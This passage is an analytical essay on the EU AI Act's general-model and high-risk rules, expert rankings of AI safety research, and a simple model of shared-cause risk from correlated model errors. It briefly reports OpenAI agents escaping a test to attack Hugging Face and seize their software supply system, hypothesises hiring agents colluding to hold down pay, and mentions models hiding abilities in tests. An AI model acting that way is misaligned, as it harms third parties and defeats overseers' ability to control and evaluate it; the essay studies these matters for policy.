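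The next level is high-risk uses, which are legal but come with duties. One group is uses in listed areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The other is AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, such as some medical software. The 2026 amendments narrowed this second group. Software that detects a dangerous fault in a lift still counts as a safety component, but software that only shortens waiting times doesn't.

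A company that sells a high-risk system must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and keep checking once customers use the system. A system in a listed area can be exempt from these duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. The company decides this itself and must document its decision. It can't use this exemption for a system that profiles people.

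### Rules for general models

The second track begins with modest duties for every company that provides a general model. Each must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, its guidelines treat a model as general if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications).

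The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for dangers that come specifically from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take about a month to reach that threshold.

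Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general models.

Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists the criteria, which include how many people use the model, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. These criteria suit AI agents, but the Commission applies them to one model at a time. If general ability emerged from a network of small models, as Tomašev and colleagues expect, perhaps none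 of those models would qualify.

### Why the tracks moved at different speeds

| Rules | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in listed areas, such as recruitment | Will apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Will apply from 2 August 2028 |
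| Duties of companies that provide general models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

Most of the high-risk duties were supposed to start in August 2026. The amendments delayed them because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready and many countries were late setting up their authorities. The general-model track needed much less preparation because it has one supervisor and companies could follow a code of practice while formal standards were missing.

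The delay may leave some systems outside the law even after the new dates. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that if a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties by making no significant changes to its design. Most AI products change too often for this to last, but how long it lasts will depend on which changes count as significant.

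The Act's rules for general models were quicker to put into practice than its rules for uses, by 28 months if we compare when the duties start. We can't yet tell which set of rules prevents more harm, because the main duties for uses have not begun.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers of general models, test their models, order changes, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

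The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

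Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers cases like the attack on Hugging Face. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased research model.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they begin to apply when a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The Act's text offers limited support for this argument. It covers tests in real-world conditions, but defines them as tests of a system's intended purpose that somebody sets up outside the laboratory, and a model's escape hardly fits that definition.

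The Commission probably has a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents and was already public. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. But if the research model falls outside the Act, a developer could have the fewest duties while running its newest and least understood systems.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. Regnier's description fits the powers over general models, but not the high-risk duties, which do not apply yet.

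On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which models caused them, what happened in Europe and what the companies had changed. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that both companies had filed incident reports. But Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said she lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She described formal investigations as a possible next step, so a fine was probably not imminent.

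### A hiring agent under the Act

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI agent to hire shop staff. A software company built the agent on another company's general model, whose training compute exceeded the 10^25 threshold. The agent ranks applications, then negotiates pay and starting dates with agents that represent applicants and recruitment agencies.

| Harm | Who answers for it under the Act |
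|---|---|
| The agent ranks women lower because of how the software company adapted the model | The software company, from December 2027 |
| The supermarket adds a tool that guesses applicants' religion from videos of their faces | The supermarket and the tool's seller, already |
| The model's hacking ability lets the agent break into a former employer's computers | The model's developer, if it failed to assess or reduce the risk, already |
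| Agents for different parties produce an unfair result together | Possibly nobody |

Responsibility is less clear when a flaw in the model looks like a problem with its use. Suppose 200 companies build hiring products on a general model that slightly favours men. The model is a shared cause of bias in their products, and its developer is best placed to fix it. But smaller models may have the same bias, in which case it isn't specific to advanced capabilities and may not count as a systemic risk. Each company would then have to find and correct the bias separately.

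Harm that arises between agents is even harder to address. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. The supermarket's agent may therefore prefer applications written by agents that run on the same general model. Somebody who wrote their own application would then be at a disadvantage, even though every agent had done its task.

The Act requires the software company to consider foreseeable misuse, whose definition mentions interaction with other AI systems. But the company's duty covers only risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving customers technical information. It can test its agent against a few common models, but it can't control which agents applicants will use next year. Applicants who use an agent privately have no duties under the Act, and nobody has to test the whole combination.

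Suppose ten supermarkets use such agents, and each agent learns from the others' offers that it needn't raise pay. Competition law may not help if the supermarkets never made an agreement. The incident-reporting rules may not help either, because they cover events such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. Slightly lower pay for thousands of people would probably not count.

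Supervision is also divided. A national authority would oversee the supermarket's agent, and the AI Office would oversee the model. A recruitment agency's agent might come under an authority in another country. If the model's developer had also built the hiring agent, the AI Office would normally supervise both the model and the agent, so it would have a better chance of tracing a fault between them.

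### The case for rules by use

The harm a model's mistakes do depends on where it is used. A model that wrongly predicts which films people will like does little harm, but an applicant may miss out on a job if an employer uses the same model to rank candidates. Regulators who know a field can tell which mistakes matter. Medical device inspectors, for example, already have procedures for testing products and withdrawing faulty ones. The 2026 amendments let the Commission drop some of the Act's requirements for certain products where existing product law protects people equally well.

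Rules for uses also cover specialised systems that contain no general model, which are common in Drexler's scenario. A hiring program can discriminate even if it took little computing power to train.

The main weakness is that legislators have to name the uses in advance. The list includes setting prices for life and health insurance but not for petrol or rent, so most of the pricing programs that keep prices high would not count as high-risk. The Commission can add uses within the areas already on the list, but adding a new area requires new legislation.

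General agents make the list harder to apply because a system's risk category depends on the purpose its seller states. An agent sold to answer email can start ranking job applicants if a manager asks it to. Under Article 25, a customer that gives a system a high-risk purpose can take on the seller's duties. A small employer may not realise it has taken on these duties, and could hardly test the model even if it knew.

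Businesses have also complained about the burden of compliance, which was heavier than expected, according to the amending law. Enforcement will depend on authorities in 27 countries. OPI, a Greek copyright organisation, notes that these authorities need enough resources for the rules to work. A company might therefore face strict checks in one country and almost none in another.

### The case for rules at the source

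Few companies build the most advanced models. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only "a handful" had developed models with systemic risk. An improvement to such a model applies even to uses that no legislator has thought of. It can also reduce dangers that aren't tied to a field of use. For example, the Act's high-risk list doesn't cover an agent that breaks out of a test to attack another company, because the agent is not a hiring system or a medical device.

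Critics doubt that the Commission can check what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want full enforcement but point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, so they say the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

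That would take more staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general models by 2030. Still, it may be easier to find 160 specialists for one office than a competent team in each of 27 countries.

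The number of companies may also grow. The Commission estimated in 2024 that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and this cost will fall as chips and methods improve. The Commission is reviewing the threshold. Raising it would keep the group small but might exempt some dangerous models from the stricter duties, while leaving it unchanged would give the Commission's staff more and more models to supervise.

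A model's developer also can't know how every customer will use it. The developer can make the model less likely to discriminate in general, but doesn't know what a supermarket needs from a shop assistant or which agents the supermarket's agent will meet. So the two sets of rules are poor substitutes for each other. Rules for general models suit dangerous abilities and causes of failure that many systems share, while rules for particular uses suit mistakes that only someone who knows the field would recognise.

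### US states that regulate large developers

Some US states have laws that apply only to the developers of AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers large developers, takes effect in January 2027.

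California's law is narrower than the EU's, and its penalties are lower, at up to $1 million per violation. But it explicitly requires developers to address catastrophic risks from models they use internally, whereas it is disputed whether the AI Act covers such use. California's law has no rules for hiring, so an applicant whom the supermarket's agent had treated unfairly would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

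### How regulators could test agents together

Regulators can use the year before the high-risk duties begin to prepare for harm from interactions between AI systems. The amended Act allows the AI Office to set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop and test AI under official supervision. The AI Office could invite several companies to run their hiring agents against each other in the sandbox. However, this EU-level sandbox is only for systems the AI Office supervises, so national authorities would have to run similar tests for most independent software companies.

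An easier opportunity is open until 15 January 2027. Uuk reports that the Commission is asking for comments on a form for assessing effects on fundamental rights. Certain users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, will have to complete it before they start using a system. Someone could propose adding a question about which outside agents the system will deal with and what happens if those agents change. Private employers such as the supermarket generally won't have to complete the form, but authorities would at least learn from the answers which public employers' agents they should test together.

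## How experts have ranked the research

Regulators can hardly require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, so a law's value depends partly on existing research. Researchers have tried several times since 2020 to rank that research, but their methods differ so much that averaging the results would make little sense.

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scores ten fields. Critch assigned the scores alone and called them entirely subjective. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked specialists about 105 narrower topics. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked experts about 27 measures that AI companies could adopt. The Singapore Consensus lists priorities that researchers, companies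 and government institutes agreed on at a conference in May 2026, but it does not score them.

### Critch's scores for a world of many systems

Critch asked which fields help prevent harm from AI on the scale of human extinction. His table gives each field separate scores out of 10 for how much it helps with this, how much a researcher learns by working in it, and how neglected it is, so a high score isn't always a recommendation.

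| Field | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
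| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Critch expected most of the existential risk from AI to come from the complicated behaviour of many interacting systems. He still gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems in a shared environment, a score of only 2, because he was judging what people would do with the results. He thought companies would mostly use them to deploy fleets of fast machines, and that agents that had learned to cooperate might do so at people's expense. He made a partial exception for research on getting separately trained agents to cooperate while they compete, since this could prevent destructive conflicts. He also thought researchers would learn a lot from seeing how hard it is to make such systems behave well.

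He based his high scores on a theory about regulation. A company can resist a rule by claiming that nobody could comply with it. That claim is plausible if the necessary technique is ten years away, but much less so if researchers have already published it. Critch therefore favoured fields that prepare for demands the public is likely to make later. Computational social choice, for example, studies how algorithms can turn many people's views into a group decision. He expected society to need such methods once AI systems acted too quickly for people to supervise.

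Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do. Critch pointed out that a drug company needs authorisation, standard safety procedures and outside audits before it can work with dangerous viruses, but in 2020 a technology company could develop almost any AI system in private. He also thought that in Drexler's scenario, people would need automated ways to hold large numbers of agents to account.

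One of his calculations shows why he worried about large numbers. If AI systems perform an operation a million times, each operation must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994% for there to be even a 55% chance of no catastrophe. A developer would need millions of tests to confirm such a rate, and the tests would be informative only if conditions stayed the same afterwards.

Critch didn't combine his scores, but multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a rough idea of where one more researcher might matter most. For 2020, accountability comes first with 56 and interpretability second with 48. With his forecasts for 2030, accountability still leads with 40, but interpretability drops to 16, behind computational social choice, agent foundations and human-robot interaction. He expected companies to fund interpretability themselves because it would help them develop products.

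### Whether aligning each system is enough

Critch rated the helpfulness of preference learning, which models what people want, at 1 out of 10, and he considered most alignment research similarly unhelpful. He expected companies to do this work anyway because they need reliable products that do what customers want. He thought extra progress would mainly bring forward the release of powerful systems and leave less time to agree on rules for them.

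Christiano objected in the comments that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company will release a product once its reliability and speed scores add up to 100, and the scores are now 60 and 30. If safety researchers add 10 points of reliability, the company releases the product at 70 and 30. Without their work, the company might have added 10 points of speed instead and released it at 60 and 40. In Critch's model, the company waits for a reliability of 70 either way, so the research changes only the release date. Critch replied that reliability was so important in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor.

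Christiano also thought that if AI systems served their users faithfully, existing institutions could handle much of the remaining problem. The systems could represent people in markets and democracies or help them negotiate agreements. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't make society healthier. He also wanted systems to be transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

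The pricing programs support Critch on this point, because each served its owner and customers still overpaid. But they don't justify a score of 1 for alignment. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want reliable agents, but hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Rohin Shah reviewed the scores in his *Alignment Newsletter* and thought the disagreement was mainly about which risks are larger. He had estimated a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from systems that don't try to do what people intend, if nobody intervened out of concern for the long-term future. He put it no higher because companies already had strong incentives to prevent such a catastrophe. But he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the remaining problems, so he disagreed with ranking governance so far above alignment.

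Another commenter, Daniel Filan, doubted that accountability is good by default. For instance, established companies can influence a regulator and use its rules to keep out competitors. The score of 8 therefore makes sense only for rules that hold companies to account for the right things.

### What specialists would do with $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, then rated the topics in them from 1 to 5 on two measures:

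- **Importance:** whether solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25 and ranked the 76 topics that had at least three ratings on each measure. These are some of the results.

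| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing models for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
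| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| 17 | Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 |
| 32 | Debate between models, with a human judge | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 41 | Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| 64 | Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 | 3.50 | 9.80 |
| 69 | Training models on feedback from AI | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 |
| 76 | Theory of how training searches for good solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

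All six research topics on groups of agents ranked in the top 18. Tests for particular domains ranked even higher, but these are tests of what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. The researchers left out protections further from the model, so we can't use the survey to choose between testing a model for biological dangers and improving DNA screening.

Mechanism design got low ratings in the survey, although much of Google DeepMind's plan for markets of agents is based on it. It means designing rules and incentives so that agents pursuing their own interests produce a good result for everyone. Critch included it in computational social choice, which he rated 7 out of 10. Only four or five people rated it in the survey, and they may not have associated market rules with severe harm. But small losses can add up. If coordinated rents cost each renter an estimated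 $70 a month, about 12 million renters would together lose $10 billion in a year.

Several well-known methods for aligning general models ranked in the middle or lower half. This is partly due to the two-year limit, which favours building a test over solving a basic problem. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term research.

The $10 million limit also lowered the rank of some expensive security work. Experts rated supply-chain security, which checks that the software and hardware behind an AI system are genuine and intact, as important as multi-agent security but much less tractable. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents took control of the system that supplied them with software, so this work now looks more urgent than its 41st place suggests. For a donor with $100 million, the importance column is probably a better guide than the overall rank.

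Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly lists the most important work separately from the most cost-effective. The cost-effective list leans towards shared tools, assessment methods and incident response. The work listed as most important tends to require governments or deep technical research, and much of it is also among the hardest to carry out.

### How much weight 53 answers can bear

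Some of the survey's rankings could easily change. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the topic would have fallen to sixth place. Nine people rated agent monitoring and largely agreed, so its fourth place is more reliable.

People may also favour their own field, and the survey encouraged them to rate only what they knew. The researchers who rated multi-agent security probably had a professional interest in it. But this bias can't fully explain the ratings, because people who chose the theory of deep learning gave some of its topics an average importance of only 2.

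The ranking leaves out accountability, which shared Critch's top score, and topics in fairness, because too few people rated them. About 84% of those who gave their background came from computer science or machine learning, and only 7% from public policy. A survey of lawyers and economists might have produced a full set of ratings for accountability and very few for interpretability.

The rankings also depend on how topics are divided. Critch gave interpretability a single score, but O'Brien and colleagues split it into separate topics. Checking whether interpretability methods work came 13th, while analysing the features and circuits inside a model came 60th, though its raters disagreed strongly. Two funders could therefore both follow expert advice to support interpretability and pay for very different projects.

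### Measures for companies that build general models

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts, and 76 responded. About 38% of them specialised in AI safety, and the rest in critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks or discrimination. The respondents judged how well each of the 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination.

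Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information ranked highest. Between 70% and 91% of experts agreed that this would be effective, depending on the kind of risk. For assessing risks before release, 70% to 86% agreed, and for outside audits before release, 62% to 87% did. When each expert chose ten measures to combine, almost two-thirds included outside audits. The experts were more divided about banning high-stakes uses and protecting companies' models from theft.

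Agreement on whistleblower protection varied by 9 percentage points between the four kinds of risk, whereas agreement on filtering a model's inputs and outputs varied by 33. This is some evidence that whistleblower protection carries over better from one kind of risk to another. The difference is plausible, because an employee can report any danger but a filter has to recognise a particular kind of dangerous content.

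The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. These assumptions are optimistic, since even the EU's reporting rules have not given the responsible commissioner complete information. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, but only 8% of them worked in industry, which would have to implement the measures.

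None of the 27 measures specifically addresses interactions between AI systems. The survey was about what a company that provides a large general model should do, so it can't show that experts consider these interactions unimportant. Incident reporting might still help, because a victim can report harm before anyone knows which system or combination of systems caused it.

### The Singapore Consensus

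More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and earlier lists of priorities, then revised the text over several rounds of comments. This process works well for finding research that nearly everyone can support, but less well for deciding what to leave out, since participants have little reason to object to one more item.

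The 2025 edition had three parts: assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems after release. The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone isn't enough. The contributors estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If so, a safeguard that exists only in closed models may delay a new kind of misuse by at most a year.

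The contributors also sorted their priorities by policy area.

| Area | Examples of priorities |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Harder tests of hacking ability, faster patching, monitoring groups of agents |
| Biology and chemistry | Studies of how much AI helps attackers, filtering training data, screening DNA orders worldwide |
| Child safety | Removing abuse material from training data, safeguards that survive changes to a model |
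| Mental health | Trials of effects on users, tests for models that reinforce harmful beliefs |
| Agents in the economy | Isolation, defences against hidden commands, adversarial tests of several agents together |
| Open-weight models | Testing what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm, tracing harmful models |
| Loss of control | Tests that work even if a model recognises them, checks on AI systems that supervise other AI |

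Most areas include both work on general models and protections specific to the area. In biology, for example, the contributors want developers to filter training data and DNA suppliers to screen orders. They don't say which to fund if there is money for only one, so the document is more useful for choosing projects within an area than between areas.

In child safety, they consider the science relatively mature and see a greater need for common standards and wider adoption. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This supports Critch's high score for accountability, because a company that ignores existing safeguards may ignore new ones too. In such cases, a donor could do more good by getting companies to adopt what already works than by funding another method.

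The document covers only technical research on general-purpose AI. It leaves out policy research and specialised systems, such as a program that only sets petrol prices. For someone who accepts Drexler's scenario, this excludes a large part of the problem.

A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Another is multi-agent stability. The contributors acknowledge that the practices behind the principles vary greatly in maturity, and that those for multi-agent systems are among the areas still under research. The specialists in the IAPS survey thought that $10 million per topic would bring real progress on groups of agents within two years. That may still be right, but by mid-2026 the research hadn't yet produced settled practices for companies to follow.

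### Where the money goes

Surveys influence research only if funders act on them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a total he expects to exceed $1 billion soon. These grantmakers' beliefs about where the danger lies may therefore shape the field more than any published ranking.

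Open Philanthropy (2025), a large funder, asked for proposals in 21 technical areas and marked its favourites. One of these was research on jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards) and unintentional misalignment. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy explains that it is funding the programme because AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it planned to spend $40 million. Split evenly, that would be just under $2 million per area, about a fifth of the sum the IAPS specialists considered for each topic.

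Google DeepMind's $10 million multi-agent fund is a quarter the size of Open Philanthropy's programme, which suggests that research on groups of agents gets less funding than its high rank would justify. However, these are only two programmes from different years, and including companies' own spending would probably change the comparison.

Testing models for dangerous abilities also ranked highly, but companies, governments and non-profit organisations are already involved in it. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million for benchmarks of how well agents perform realistic tasks. They still consider tests of dangerous abilities underfunded relative to their importance. Companies may have a reason to neglect checking whether models hide their abilities in tests, because a model that does so can appear to comply with the rules.

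Some funders start from a different view of the risk. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker who funds only projects that might delay or prevent an unaligned superintelligence, which the grantmaker believes would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. This position is close to Ngo's argument for putting agents first. A survey of promising topics would not change this grantmaker's mind, because they would reject most of the topics before considering cost.

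### Missing costs and old models

None of the rankings estimates what a given reduction in risk would cost. Two experts may both "agree" that a topic would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, even if one thinks it could halve the risk and the other thinks it could cut it by a tenth. A donor therefore wouldn't necessarily achieve twice as much by funding a topic with a promise score of 20 as by funding one with a score of 10. The IAPS specialists also considered the same $10 million for every topic, although a theorist may need only a salary and a computer, while a secure data centre costs far more.

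Expert opinions also go out of date quickly. Critch published his scores two years before chat assistants came into wide use. The experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues had models such as GPT-4o in mind. O'Brien and colleagues note that, by the time they published, models trained to reason at length had already raised new safety problems. The survey in IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

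Agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people were involved. Tim Schreier, who worked on the survey with Uuk, also contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as did a member of IAPS. Noemi Dreksler, another of Uuk's co-authors, gave feedback to O'Brien and colleagues. The researchers also read much of the same literature and may have picked up the same blind spots from it.

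Researchers could test some of these judgements against results. The specialists predicted that spending $10 million on a single topic over two years would bring measurable progress. The partners behind the multi-agent fund could write down now what they would count as significant progress, and ask people outside the field to compare the results with that standard in 2028. The fund has to spread the same amount across several topics, so disappointing results wouldn't prove the specialists wrong, but good results would suggest they had been too cautious.

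## Comparing general and domain-specific work with a simple model

None of the expert rankings shows how much a given project would lower the total risk from AI, but a short calculation can show what that depends on. Its probabilities are all invented, so it illustrates the comparison and does not estimate the actual risk.

### Ten domains and one shared cause

Suppose ten domains use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the next decade from causes specific to that domain. There is also a 5% chance (*s*) of a catastrophe from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a widely used general model.

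It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. Each domain has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe of its own. If these risks are independent, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 90.4%. There is a 95% chance that the shared cause does no harm either, and 95% of 90.4% is 85.9%. The total risk is the remaining 14.1%. In general:

total risk = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − risk of domain 1) × … × (1 − risk of domain 10)

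The table compares three projects that cost the same. A domain project halves the risk in one domain, as better DNA screening might in biology. A monitoring project removes a tenth of the domain-specific risk in every domain. A general-model project halves *s*. The table shows how many percentage points each project takes off the total risk, first with the numbers above and then with two changes.

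| | Original numbers | No shared cause (*s* = 0) | One domain at 10% instead of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk before any project | 14.1% | 9.6% | 21.9% |
| Halve one domain's risk (the riskiest, if they differ) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Stop a tenth of the risk in every domain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Halve *s* | 2.3 | 0 | 2.1 |

The general-model project does the most good with the original numbers. If there is no shared cause, it achieves nothing, and monitoring does the most good. If one domain is ten times as dangerous as the others, working on that domain does about twice as much good as halving *s*.

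The general-model project does better than monitoring as long as *s* is above about 2%, and better than the domain project as long as *s* is larger than that domain's own risk. A donor therefore only needs to know whether *s* is above or below these values, not its precise value.

### What the numbers hide

Halving *s* may be much harder than halving one domain's risk. With the original numbers, a general-model project that removed a fifth of *s* would do about as much good as monitoring, and one that removed a tenth would match the domain project. Someone who expects alignment research to remove less than a tenth of *s* should prefer the other projects.

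The result for the domain project also depends on where people draw the boundaries between domains. If biology counts as two domains with a risk of about 0.5% each, halving the risk in one of them saves only 0.2 points. The other two projects save as much as before.

Monitoring may deserve a higher score, because people who watch AI systems in use might also notice a shared flaw before it does much damage. If monitoring stopped a tenth of *s* as well, it would save 1.3 points instead of 0.9.

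The calculation also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. A shared cause could strike all ten domains at once, which would be far worse than a catastrophe in one. If we count the expected number of domains harmed, halving *s* does about 26 times as much good as monitoring, compared with 2.6 times if we count only the chance of any catastrophe.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

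For *s* to be large, many products must share the same flaw, the flaw must be dangerous, and something must trigger it in many places before anyone can fix it. Researchers have mostly studied the first condition, by measuring how often different language models make the same mistakes. Their results can't give us a value for *s*, but they help show whether using several models offers much protection.

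In their study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues also examined 349 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. On another leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

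They also tested how this could affect job applicants. Twenty language models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms used the ratings to interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a different language model, around 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would pick the same people. Some of these applicants may have been rejected correctly because they were unsuitable for the job.

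Using more varied models can also make decisions less accurate. Simulated firms hired the best applicants more often when each used a recent model from a different company than when they picked models at random, even though the recent models' errors were more alike. Hospitals and banks may reasonably choose the most accurate model available, and if they all do, *s* may rise.

### Whether the questions were simply hard

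*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises an objection to such studies. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions that two models always get right and 50 hard ones that each gets wrong 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each model is wrong on 30% of the whole test, so we might expect both to be wrong on 9 questions out of 100. In fact both will be wrong on about 18, simply because the same questions are hard for both.

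When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty, most of the unexplained similarity between models on one leaderboard disappeared, and some pairs looked slightly less alike than chance would predict. But they had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard, which can hide the similarity. They showed this with OpenAI's models, which looked almost unrelated when analysed on their own and similar only after the researchers added other companies' models.

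They concluded that the Hugging Face models share some errors for reasons other than difficulty, since the models fell into groups that roughly matched their developers. They couldn't tell whether the same was true of the models on the other leaderboard, which covers many of the best-known commercial models.

The reason models fail together may not affect the size of *s*. If every model misreads the same unusual medical scan, patients suffer whether the cause is shared training data or a difficult scan. But the reason does affect the remedy. A hospital can avoid a blind spot that comes from one company's training by adding a different model. If the scan is hard for every model, another AI's opinion won't help much, so the hospital needs a better model or a doctor to check such cases.

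### Whether a more varied set of models helps

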